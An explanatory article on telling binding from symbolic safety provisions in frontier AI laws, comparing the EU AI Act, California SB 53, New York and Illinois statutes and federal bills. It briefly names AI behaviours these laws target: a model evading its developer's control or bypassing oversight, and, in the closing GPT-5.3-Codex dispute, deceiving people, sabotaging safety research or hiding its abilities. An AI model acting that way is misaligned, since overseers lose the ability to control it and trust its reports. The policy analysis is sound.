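# How to tell strong from weak safety provisions in AI legislation

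## What do broad AI safety laws require, and of whom?

Broad AI safety laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent very large-scale harm. The European Union passed its law in 2024, and California enacted the first American one in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed their own, and members of Congress have made several proposals.

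### Which models and companies the laws cover

Legislators used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, to single out the most advanced models without naming them. California's SB 53, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, use the same threshold.

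Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory controlled by a large company qualifies as large.

The three states require more of large frontier developers than of others. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their own models in-house.

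The EU AI Act attaches basic duties on documentation and copyright to models trained with at least 10^23 operations, and heavier safety duties to models at 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The European AI Office can also designate a smaller model directly. The paper cites Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, which as of May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outsiders' estimates, and releases since then have probably raised both numbers, but the EU rules clearly cover more models.

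Compute is a rough measure of danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024, he warned that singling out the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is open to the same objection because it keeps the compute threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for developers above the revenue threshold.

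Other drafters have tried to cover cheap but capable models. An early version of New York's act covered models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 probably prompted this provision, which the drafters later dropped. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, uses spending instead. It covers a model if the developer has spent more than $5 million on compute for it and more than $100 million on models over the previous year.

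Thresholds also become outdated. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but changing a threshold requires a new act of the legislature. The European AI Office, by contrast, can designate a model without a new law.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or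 theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Each of these conditions narrows the definition. Harm is counted per incident, so the definition excludes harms that build up one user at a time, however many people they eventually reach. It also excludes a model's repetition of information that is already public in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would drop the single-incident condition.

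The EU's list of serious incidents is much wider. According to CSIS, an incident qualifies if it involves even one death or serious injury, a major cybersecurity breach, severe and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

### The recurring kinds of provision

Seven kinds of clause turn up again and again:

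- A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. (California's term is "frontier AI framework"; other texts have "safety and security protocol".)
- An evaluation is a test of a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, ideally before anyone uses it.
- An audit is an outside body's check on the model or on the developer's safety practices.
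- An incident report notifies a public authority, within a deadline, that something has gone seriously wrong.
- A liability rule settles who pays when a model causes harm.
- A whistleblower protection bars an employer from silencing or punishing staff who report dangers or breaches.
- A penalty is the price of breaking one of the other duties, usually a fine with a ceiling.

Few laws contain all of these provisions. New York's final text has no whistleblower section, and none of the three state laws creates a rule on liability to people injured by a model.

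### What is law and what is not

Some of these texts bind companies today, while others may never take effect. SB 1047 is the oldest American example. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. It would have put duties on operators of computing clusters and auditors as well as developers. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force.

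Older commentary on New York's RAISE Act may describe clauses that no longer exist. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. An amendment then replaced the whole article. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert, reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date of the Illinois law, but the statute delays the framework and audit duties until 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) already describes the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

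Congress has enacted nothing comparable. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which is text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. Seven weeks later, the same two sponsors introduced its core provisions, on frontier models, as the FRONTIER Act. They aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

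By December, three proposals were live, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026): a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, without Obernolte's name on it; the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

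Voluntary instruments supplement these laws. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models details how a company can meet the AI Act's four broadly worded safety duties: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. A company that doesn't sign the code must still meet those duties. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have a safety accord with the White House. They have now accepted deadlines under it, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

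| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law in force | Enacted June 2024 | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | Law in force | Signed 29 September 2025; effective 1 January 2026 | Goodwin |
| New York RAISE Act | Law not yet in force | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
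| Illinois SB 315 | Law not yet in force | Signed July 2026; effective 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Morrison Foerster; Illinois General Assembly |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | First version introduced 23 July 2026; revised version out by December | Ripon Advance; Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | New in the week to 4 December 2026 | Hashim and colleagues |
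| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft | New in the week to 4 December 2026 | Hashim and colleagues |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Released 4 June 2026 | CSIS |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code | Final version 2025 | CSIS |
| White House accord | Nonbinding accord | First deadline 31 December 2026 | Stan; Political Wire |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed bill | Vetoed September 2024 | CSIS |

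### Where the texts agree and where they part

The widest comparison of these instruments, by CSIS, runs through June 2026 and covers nine frameworks. Six are state bills or laws: California's two, New York's, Illinois's, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety chapter of the EU code, the commitments that leading AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a model transparency framework that the AI company Anthropic proposed to legislators.

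All nine documents give the developer four duties: to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the risks of its models and take measures to reduce those risks. All except Anthropic's also include security measures to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. All except the Seoul commitments and New York's act include whistleblower protections.

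Besides their compute thresholds, the texts differ in who owes the duties and which risks they cover. California and New York place duties only on developers, while Illinois and Michigan also place them on outside evaluators. The American bills all cover mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model with little human control, and most add loss of control over the model itself. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Incident reporting requirements vary too, and the weakest is in Michigan's bill, which lets the developer decide whether to report at all. CSIS's comparison groups Illinois with the states that typically allow 15 days for an incident report, but the enacted text gives 72 hours, so the statutes are a safer guide on some details.

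The lists look alike for several reasons, though CSIS doubts that Europe exported its model. Most of the American bills take their compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and many of the same people worked on several of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. The same few companies commented on nearly all of the texts. Bills also lost their most contested clauses before enactment, and the ones that became law stayed close to what leading developers were already doing. California's legislators acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53, which describe published safety frameworks as an existing industry practice.

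A shared heading is weak evidence that two provisions impose the same duty. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which CSIS reads as leaving the use of an auditor optional. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire theirs by the end of December 2026. A checklist of topics would count all three as covering outside safety checks. But once both deadlines had passed, a large developer that had signed the accord and hired no auditor would be breaking Illinois law and its commitment under the accord, while it would be violating California's law only if its own framework had promised an audit.

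## How can a reader tell a binding obligation from a symbolic one?

A clause creates a binding obligation if it puts a duty on a named party, if someone can establish that the party has broken it, and if the breach has a legal consequence. A symbolic provision expresses concern or intent but compels no one to act differently. Many clauses in AI laws and bills lie somewhere in between, and official-sounding wording can make it hard to see where. Six questions help:

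1. Who must act, and is the verb "shall" or "may"?
2. What triggers the duty, and who decides that the trigger has occurred?
3. What standard must the party meet, and who sets it?
4. Who checks, and with what access?
5. What follows a breach, and who can bring the case?
6. When does the duty start, and can it lapse or can someone waive it?

### What to look for in each answer

"Shall" and "must" impose a duty, "should" recommends, and "may" gives a permission or a power. That power can be substantial, as when a regulator may demand a developer's test records. The words after the verb can remove much of a duty's force. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a study of how international agreements bind states, gives the example of the International Monetary Fund's articles, which require member countries only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, with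 due regard to their circumstances. A duty is also weaker if the provision doesn't name who must carry it out. "Testing shall take place before release", for example, doesn't say whom a court could hold responsible.

A trigger that outsiders can observe, such as a release date, is stronger than one that depends on the developer's own judgement. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold of 10^25 operations carries systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds a state-of-the-art test and a severity test, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A model must meet all three Korean conditions, which leaves more to prove and dispute. Michigan's bill, which makes incident reports optional, is at the weak extreme.

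The standard can come from the statute, an agency, the courts, an industry body or the company itself. The Illinois act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but, as the AI law researcher Bullock points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), gives no agency explicit power to define them. The Great American AI Act would let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of developers' safety frameworks.

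A law that leaves an agency to set the standards works only if the agency sets them. From 1970, the US Clean Air Act directed the Environmental Protection Agency to list hazardous air pollutants and set emission standards for them. In two decades, the agency set standards for seven substances (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*). Congress responded in 1990 by naming more than a hundred pollutants in the statute and requiring the agency to regulate them.

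If only the company can see whether it has met an obligation, everyone else has to take its word for it. An inspector who can read the test records, question staff and run the model will find things that a published summary leaves out. Such access is rare in the laws and policies that Schwab and colleagues studied. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 for assessment by an independent third party, and some offer a choice between the two. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority.

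A law may also penalise a developer for skipping a safety audit but not for failing one. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if the auditor then judged the developer's safety measures inadequate. The developer might have to pay for the audit but be free to ignore its findings. Enforcement also depends on who can sue. If only one public office can bring a case, it may leave a breach unpunished because it has other priorities, and even a large fine deters little if a company doubts it will ever have to pay.

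Timing is the easiest point to miss. Illinois's audit duty, for instance, will bind no one until 2028. A duty can also expire, or a later federal law can override it. Waivers need a close look too, especially at who grants them. Most arms control treaties let a country withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which Abbott and colleagues call a self-judging clause. The European Convention on Human Rights also allows exceptions, for example for national security, but a court can review whether a government was entitled to use one.

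### Why the weakest answer limits the whole clause

A clause can compel a developer only if every part of it is at least adequate. Suppose a law fines a developer $10 million for failing to report a serious incident, but lets the developer decide which incidents are serious. The fine then applies only if the developer classifies an incident as serious and still fails to report it. Raising the fine to $100 million would add almost no pressure to report, and might give the developer another reason not to classify incidents as serious.

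Schwab and colleagues apply this reasoning to incident reporting. They argue that a reporting duty can be enforced in practice only if it has all four of these parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 state no consequence, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence.

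This test can be too strict. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and they can be fined if they don't. Because the act gives no number of days, Schwab and colleagues count the chain as incomplete. But a regulator or court could decide that six months of silence was undue delay. A gap in the text is a serious weakness when only the company can fill it, but much less serious when a court or agency makes the final decision.

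### One clause, redrafted in six steps

A developer could completely ignore this invented clause without breaking it, even though it sounds responsible: "Developers should conduct appropriate testing before deployment where feasible." Each change below answers one of the six questions. "The Office" means whichever regulator the law puts in charge.

1. Name the party and change the verb: "A large frontier developer shall conduct appropriate testing before deployment where feasible." A few identifiable companies now have a duty. Any of them could still run one trivial test, or decide that testing wasn't feasible.

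2. Fix the trigger: "Before it first makes a frontier model available to anyone outside the company, or puts the model to work in its own operations, a large frontier developer shall conduct appropriate testing." An outsider can usually establish when a company released a model, though internal use is harder to see. Deleting "where feasible" takes away the company's power to decide that the duty never arose.

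3. Replace "conduct appropriate testing" with a standard: "test the model for the ability to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to carry out a cyberattack without human direction, by methods that the Office sets by rule. Until the Office makes a rule, the developer shall use methods that independent experts would accept as able to detect these abilities." The developer now knows what to look for and no longer chooses the method alone. The second sentence is there in case the Office never gets round to making a rule, as happened with most hazardous air pollutants.

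4. Add a check: "At least 30 days beforehand, the developer shall send the Office the full results, and shall give it enough access to the model and the test records to repeat any test." Someone outside the company can now discover a missing or sham test while there is still time to do something about it.

5. Add a consequence and say who can seek it: "If a developer breaches this section, the Office or the Attorney General may ask a court to impose a civil penalty of up to 1 percent of the developer's annual revenue, and to suspend use of the model until the developer complies." With two possible claimants, one office's reluctance need not end the matter. The suspension may worry a company more than the fine, if early release is worth more than 1 percent of its revenue.

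6. Settle the timing: "This section takes effect on 1 January 2028. The Office may postpone a test of a particular model by up to 60 days if it publishes its reasons. No one else may waive the duty." This restores some of the flexibility that "where feasible" offered, but the company now has to ask for it.

The new clause is around two hundred words long, up from nine, and has drawbacks that the old one didn't. It could delay useful models, lock in a poor test method, and require expertise that the Office doesn't have. It also still allows a developer to test its model, get alarming results, send them to the Office and release the model anyway, which will surprise some readers. Forbidding release in that case would make the clause stricter, but the duty to test is already binding without such a ban.

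### Binding, demanding and enforced

Critics who call a clause toothless may mean that it doesn't bind anyone, that it asks for too little, or that nobody enforces it. Each problem needs a different fix. Abbott and colleagues define legal force separately from how strict a rule is and whether anyone obeys it. They note that a nonbinding conference declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty.

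Suppose a law requires every developer to publish one page about its safety practices by 1 March and fines any that fail. That duty is fully binding, but almost any company could meet it in an afternoon. California's framework duty requires more than that, but Bullock reports that xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, complies with a document that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms. Bullock approves of the law's light touch overall, but sees no realistic way to use it to make xAI match its competitors. Only a higher minimum standard would help, because a fine for missing documents doesn't apply to a company that has published one.

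A text can also shape behaviour without binding anyone. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI creates no legally enforceable duty, but it sets testing requirements for companies that want to sell to the government. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. In both countries the pressure comes from an existing relationship with the authority that issued the text, so a reader who looked only at the wording would miss it.

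| Provision | Does it bind? | How much does it ask? | What happens in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's duty to publish a safety framework | Yes | Little about the quality of the document | A bare framework is enough |
| White House accord on hiring auditors | No | An outside audit | The first deadline is 31 December 2026 |
| Clean Air Act duty on hazardous pollutants before 1990 | Yes, on the agency | Emission standards for dangerous pollutants | The agency covered seven substances in two decades |
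| Japan's guideline on buying generative AI | No | Testing and conformity checks | Companies tend to treat ministry guidance as an order |

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues divide a rule's legal character into three dimensions. Obligation means that the rule legally binds an actor and opens the actor's conduct to scrutiny under legal procedures. Precision means that the rule states unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules.

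Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a drafter can strengthen one while weakening another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is binding and precise but delegates little authority to implement it. The Vienna Convention that preceded it was also binding, but most of its commitments were too general to require much in particular. The Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 accord on security in Europe, was fairly precise, but the governments that signed it made clear that it was not legally binding.

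Abbott and colleagues rank combinations of obligation, delegation and precision, giving obligation the most weight and precision the least. They consider many vague rules backed by a strong court virtually equal to precise ones. The ranking is their judgement rather than a measurement, and they warn against reading it as a strict order, especially in the middle.

The scheme of obligation, precision and delegation was designed for agreements between states, which have no common legislature or police force above them. A domestic AI statute starts from a stronger position because the country already has courts, but the three dimensions still fit the six questions well. Obligation depends on the verb, the consequence of a breach, the start date and the waivers. Precision depends on how clearly the text fixes the trigger and the standard. Delegation is about who decides what the text leaves open: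 whether the trigger has occurred, what the standard means, and whether the company has met it.

### Are vague words always weak?

Good drafting does not require removing every vague word, even though "appropriate testing" failed in the previous example. The law of negligence is strong evidence of this. It requires people to take reasonable care, which is about as vague as a legal standard can be, yet courts order people to pay damages for failing to meet it.

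Abbott and colleagues distinguish rules from standards. Under a rule such as "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour", the legislature decides in advance what counts as bad driving, while under a standard such as "Do not drive recklessly", a court decides afterwards, on the facts of the case. Domestic legal systems can rely on standards, they explain, because established courts and agencies gradually build up a more precise body of precedent through their decisions. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust statute, works this way, banning conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without listing them all.

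Precise rules have their own weaknesses. In one example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 would not slow them, but a rule to "drive slowly" might, if they took it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. Precision can also create loopholes, since a company that knows exactly where a threshold lies can stay just under it. Precision is a particular problem for AI because a test or a compute figure written into a statute may be out of date within a year or two.

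Europe's original competition rules combined a specific ban with a general one. They banned price-fixing, which was foreseeable, by name. They also banned agreements that distort competition, which let the European Court deal with whatever else companies came up with. An AI law could likewise require a few named tests and add a general duty of care for dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

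"Reasonable care" has force because courts define it, not the defendant. An injured person has a reason to sue, and the court must then decide what reasonable care required, usually with many earlier cases to guide it. If only the developer's own staff ever interpret "appropriate testing", it will mean whatever they find convenient. The phrase would be much stronger in a statute that let a regulator reject a test plan as inappropriate.

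Even when courts can enforce it, a vague standard may take years to acquire force in a new field. Judges have had plenty of practice with careless driving because accidents happen every day, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the catastrophes these laws aim to prevent are hopefully rare. Illinois's reference to generally accepted auditing standards has this problem because auditing frontier AI safety is so new. Bullock expects developers, who choose and pay their auditors, to favour undemanding ones. A court or professional body might eventually supply a clear standard, but nothing in the act guarantees it.

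### Laws that promise more than they deliver

Scholars of environmental law have long worried about statutes that appear to address a problem but change little. Newig (2007), in *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception*, compares Germany's Summer Smog Act of 1995, as a model case of symbolic law, with a 1983 German ordinance on large combustion plants, as a model case of the opposite. The smog act did little about ozone, but public attention to the problem dropped abruptly after it passed. Newig argues that citizens may sometimes be willing to let such laws deceive them. Because the two cases were chosen for their contrast, they don't show how common this is. Matten (2003), in *Symbolic politics in environmental regulation*, finds elements of symbolic politics in nearly every field of environmental legislation.

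Some symbolic laws are extremely strict on paper, rather than full of "should" and "where feasible". Giovinazzo recounts in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that critics of the Clean Air Act complain that Congress set worthy goals without knowing how, or even whether, anyone could reach them. One of those critics, John Dwyer, called this the pathology of symbolic legislation in the title of a 1990 article.

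A clause in an AI law can be worded as a strict obligation and still be symbolic. An example would be "A developer shall ensure that its model can never contribute to a catastrophe." The verb is mandatory and the clause allows no exceptions. But no developer could show that it had complied, so a regulator would have to either ban every frontier model or not enforce the clause, and most would probably not enforce it. A narrower duty, such as running a specified test and handing over the results, would make developers do more in practice.

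An ambitious duty can still be binding. A legislature may set a goal that industry can't yet meet in order to force it to invent a way. Whether such a duty is binding or symbolic depends partly on whether the law provides a next step if the goal proves hard to meet, such as a deadline or an agency that must set interim targets.

### Companies that adopt the forms of compliance

A duty can also lose its force after enactment. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination. Those laws were binding, but they left much of what counted as compliance undefined. Employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, argues that these structures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and then in judges' understanding of the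 law. The researchers call this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations the law is meant to govern help to determine what it means.

A later study, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, tested part of this account on a representative sample of federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Employers fared much better when judges treated the existence of a company's procedures as a sign that it hadn't discriminated, without examining whether the procedures worked. The pattern fits Edelman's theory but doesn't establish the cause. Employers with good procedures may also discriminate less, and would then deserve to win more often.

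In AI law, the obvious candidates for symbolic compliance are safety frameworks, internal review boards and audit certificates. A developer can have all of them and still release a dangerous model. If a court or regulator asks only whether a framework exists, companies will learn to produce frameworks that look good. There is little experience so far, since California's law has been in force for less than a year. Employment law also produces far more cases than AI safety law is likely to, so judges may never develop the same habits in AI cases. But a drafter can reduce the risk by making the legal test depend on what the developer did. For example, a company could satisfy "The developer shall have a procedure for securing its model weights" with paperwork alone, whereas "The developer shall secure its model weights against theft by a well-resourced criminal group" lets a court ask whether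 the procedure was adequate.

Formal structures are not always empty, either. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article about Edelman's 2016 book on the subject, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data on US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to test when a company's symbolic commitment to regulate itself is most likely to improve its compliance. They give the surrounding legal environment a critical role. An internal safety committee might behave quite differently in a company that expects inspectors than in one that doesn't.

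### How much of the AI law in twenty jurisdictions binds anyone?

Schwab and colleagues have tried to measure how much AI governance outside the United States and China has legal force. They searched for provisions on general-purpose AI in the European Union and in nineteen countries and territories, from Brazil and Kenya to Japan and the United Kingdom. None of the twenty is home to a frontier developer, by their definition. The search covered four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating and verifying AI, prohibiting and monitoring certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. By 30 July 2026 they had collected 382 provisions from 101 laws, bills, guidelines and strategies. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence.

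Each provision received two labels. One recorded its wording, such as "must", "should", "may" or an outright prohibition. The other recorded whether the document containing it was binding law, guidance, a strategy or an unenacted proposal. The "should" provisions were also divided by whether the body that issued them had enforcement powers. Of 94 provisions worded as requirements, most are in documents that are not binding law, which a search for the word "must" would not show.

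Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. A jurisdiction's total number of provisions can be misleading. The United Kingdom has 44, the second-highest count outside the EU. Twelve of them are binding, but they come from two statutes on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

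The weakness is most obvious in evaluation. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which six are in binding law and only four require anyone to carry out an evaluation or check. Most documents that call for a test don't say what result counts as failing. Eleven jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office can act on its findings.

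Schwab and colleagues conclude in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But in their detailed findings, they list two binding evaluation provisions that reach the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI law and Article 30 of South Korea's. Because these statements conflict, the safer conclusion is that such duties exist in the EU, perhaps in South Korea, and nowhere else in the sample.

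The study is a working paper still open for comments. It covers twenty jurisdictions chosen deliberately rather than at random, so the 22 percent is not an estimate for the world. It excludes defence and national security. Its categories are based partly on the EU AI Act, which, as the paper acknowledges, helps explain why the EU covers them most completely. AI models helped extract most of the records, and a researcher checked each against the original text, but outsiders can't easily repeat the check because the provision-level data are available only on request.

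The counts also depend on how a law is divided, because each section generally makes one record. A country that spreads its rules over ten short sections will seem to have more rules than a country that puts them all in one long section. A provision also counts as binding whether it requires a great deal or very little. Schwab and colleagues studied texts rather than behaviour, and interviewed experts on only three of the jurisdictions. One interview showed that Japanese companies take ministry guidance seriously, even though the dataset has no binding provisions for Japan.

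## How far does a duty to publish a safety framework bind the developer?

A duty to publish a safety framework binds a developer to whatever it promises in the framework, but may leave it free to promise very little. California's SB 53 is the best law to examine because it has applied since January 2026 and has already produced a public dispute. Much of the analysis also holds for the New York and Illinois laws, whose transparency provisions Bullock calls substantially identical to California's.

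### The duties in SB 53

In AGORA's copy of the statute, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The words "comply with" make a company's own policy legally binding. Without them, a company could publish an impressive framework and then ignore it, and the state could object only to the company misleading people.

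The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it sets the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic and what protections it applies once a model reaches them. The ten also include how the developer reviews those protections before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will bypass oversight.

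A developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it deploys the model. A large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework. Outsiders can then compare what the company promised with what it says it did. But "deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company never needs a public report, however capable it is. The state receives only confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

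SB 53 also forbids any frontier developer, large or small, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer must not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework, either. The ban isn't limited to formal reports, so a misleading claim in a blog post could violate it.

The penalty clause is narrower than these duties because it applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would violate SB 53, but the act sets no penalty for that, and the state would have to look for a remedy in another law.

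### What the developer still controls

SB 53 requires a developer to cover certain subjects in its framework but leaves the decisions about them to the developer. A company could set its threshold for dangerous biological capability so high that none of its models would reach it for years. It would still have described how it defines thresholds, and could truthfully report that each new model fell below them. The act's sentence on the quality of model reports is purely symbolic, since developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice.

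xAI's cursory framework, which Bullock judges compliant, is the usual example of how little may be enough. This is a legal researcher's reading rather than a court's, and the Attorney General could argue the opposite. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk and tells courts to interpret its provisions liberally. A document made up entirely of generalities arguably contains no protocols. But that argument would be hard to use against a company that had written something thin on all ten subjects, because the act doesn't say how much detail is enough.

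The developer can also change its promises. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after it has been adopted. It's unclear whether the developer could release a model under the changed framework before publishing the change. If it tried, its report on that model would have to summarise how it had fulfilled the framework, which might reveal the change. The published justification must be honest, since it is a statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

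Redactions also limit what outsiders can check. A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as it can without giving the information away, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. "Necessary" is a real legal test, but in practice only an investigator who obtains the unredacted text can tell whether the developer has met it.

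The good-faith defence covers a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim is still a violation. The defence applies only to statements, so a developer that breaks a promise in its framework is liable even if it honestly thought it was complying. The size of the penalty does depend on how severe the violation was.

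The table applies these rules to some invented cases.

| What a large developer does | Does it break SB 53? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes no framework | Yes | The act requires one |
| Promises a particular test before every release, then skips it | Yes | It has failed to comply with its framework |
| Promises "appropriate" tests, then runs one weak test | Probably not | Its promise left the choice of test to its own judgement |
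| Drops a promised test, publishes the change with reasons, then releases a model without the test | Probably not | It may amend its framework |
| Announces that a model passed a test that it failed | Yes, unless the statement was both reasonable and in good faith | The statement is false |
| Honestly reports alarming results and releases the model anyway | Only if its framework ruled out the release | The act itself doesn't forbid the release |

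### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as a "high" cybersecurity risk under the framework. According to the Midas Project, that classification also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

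OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

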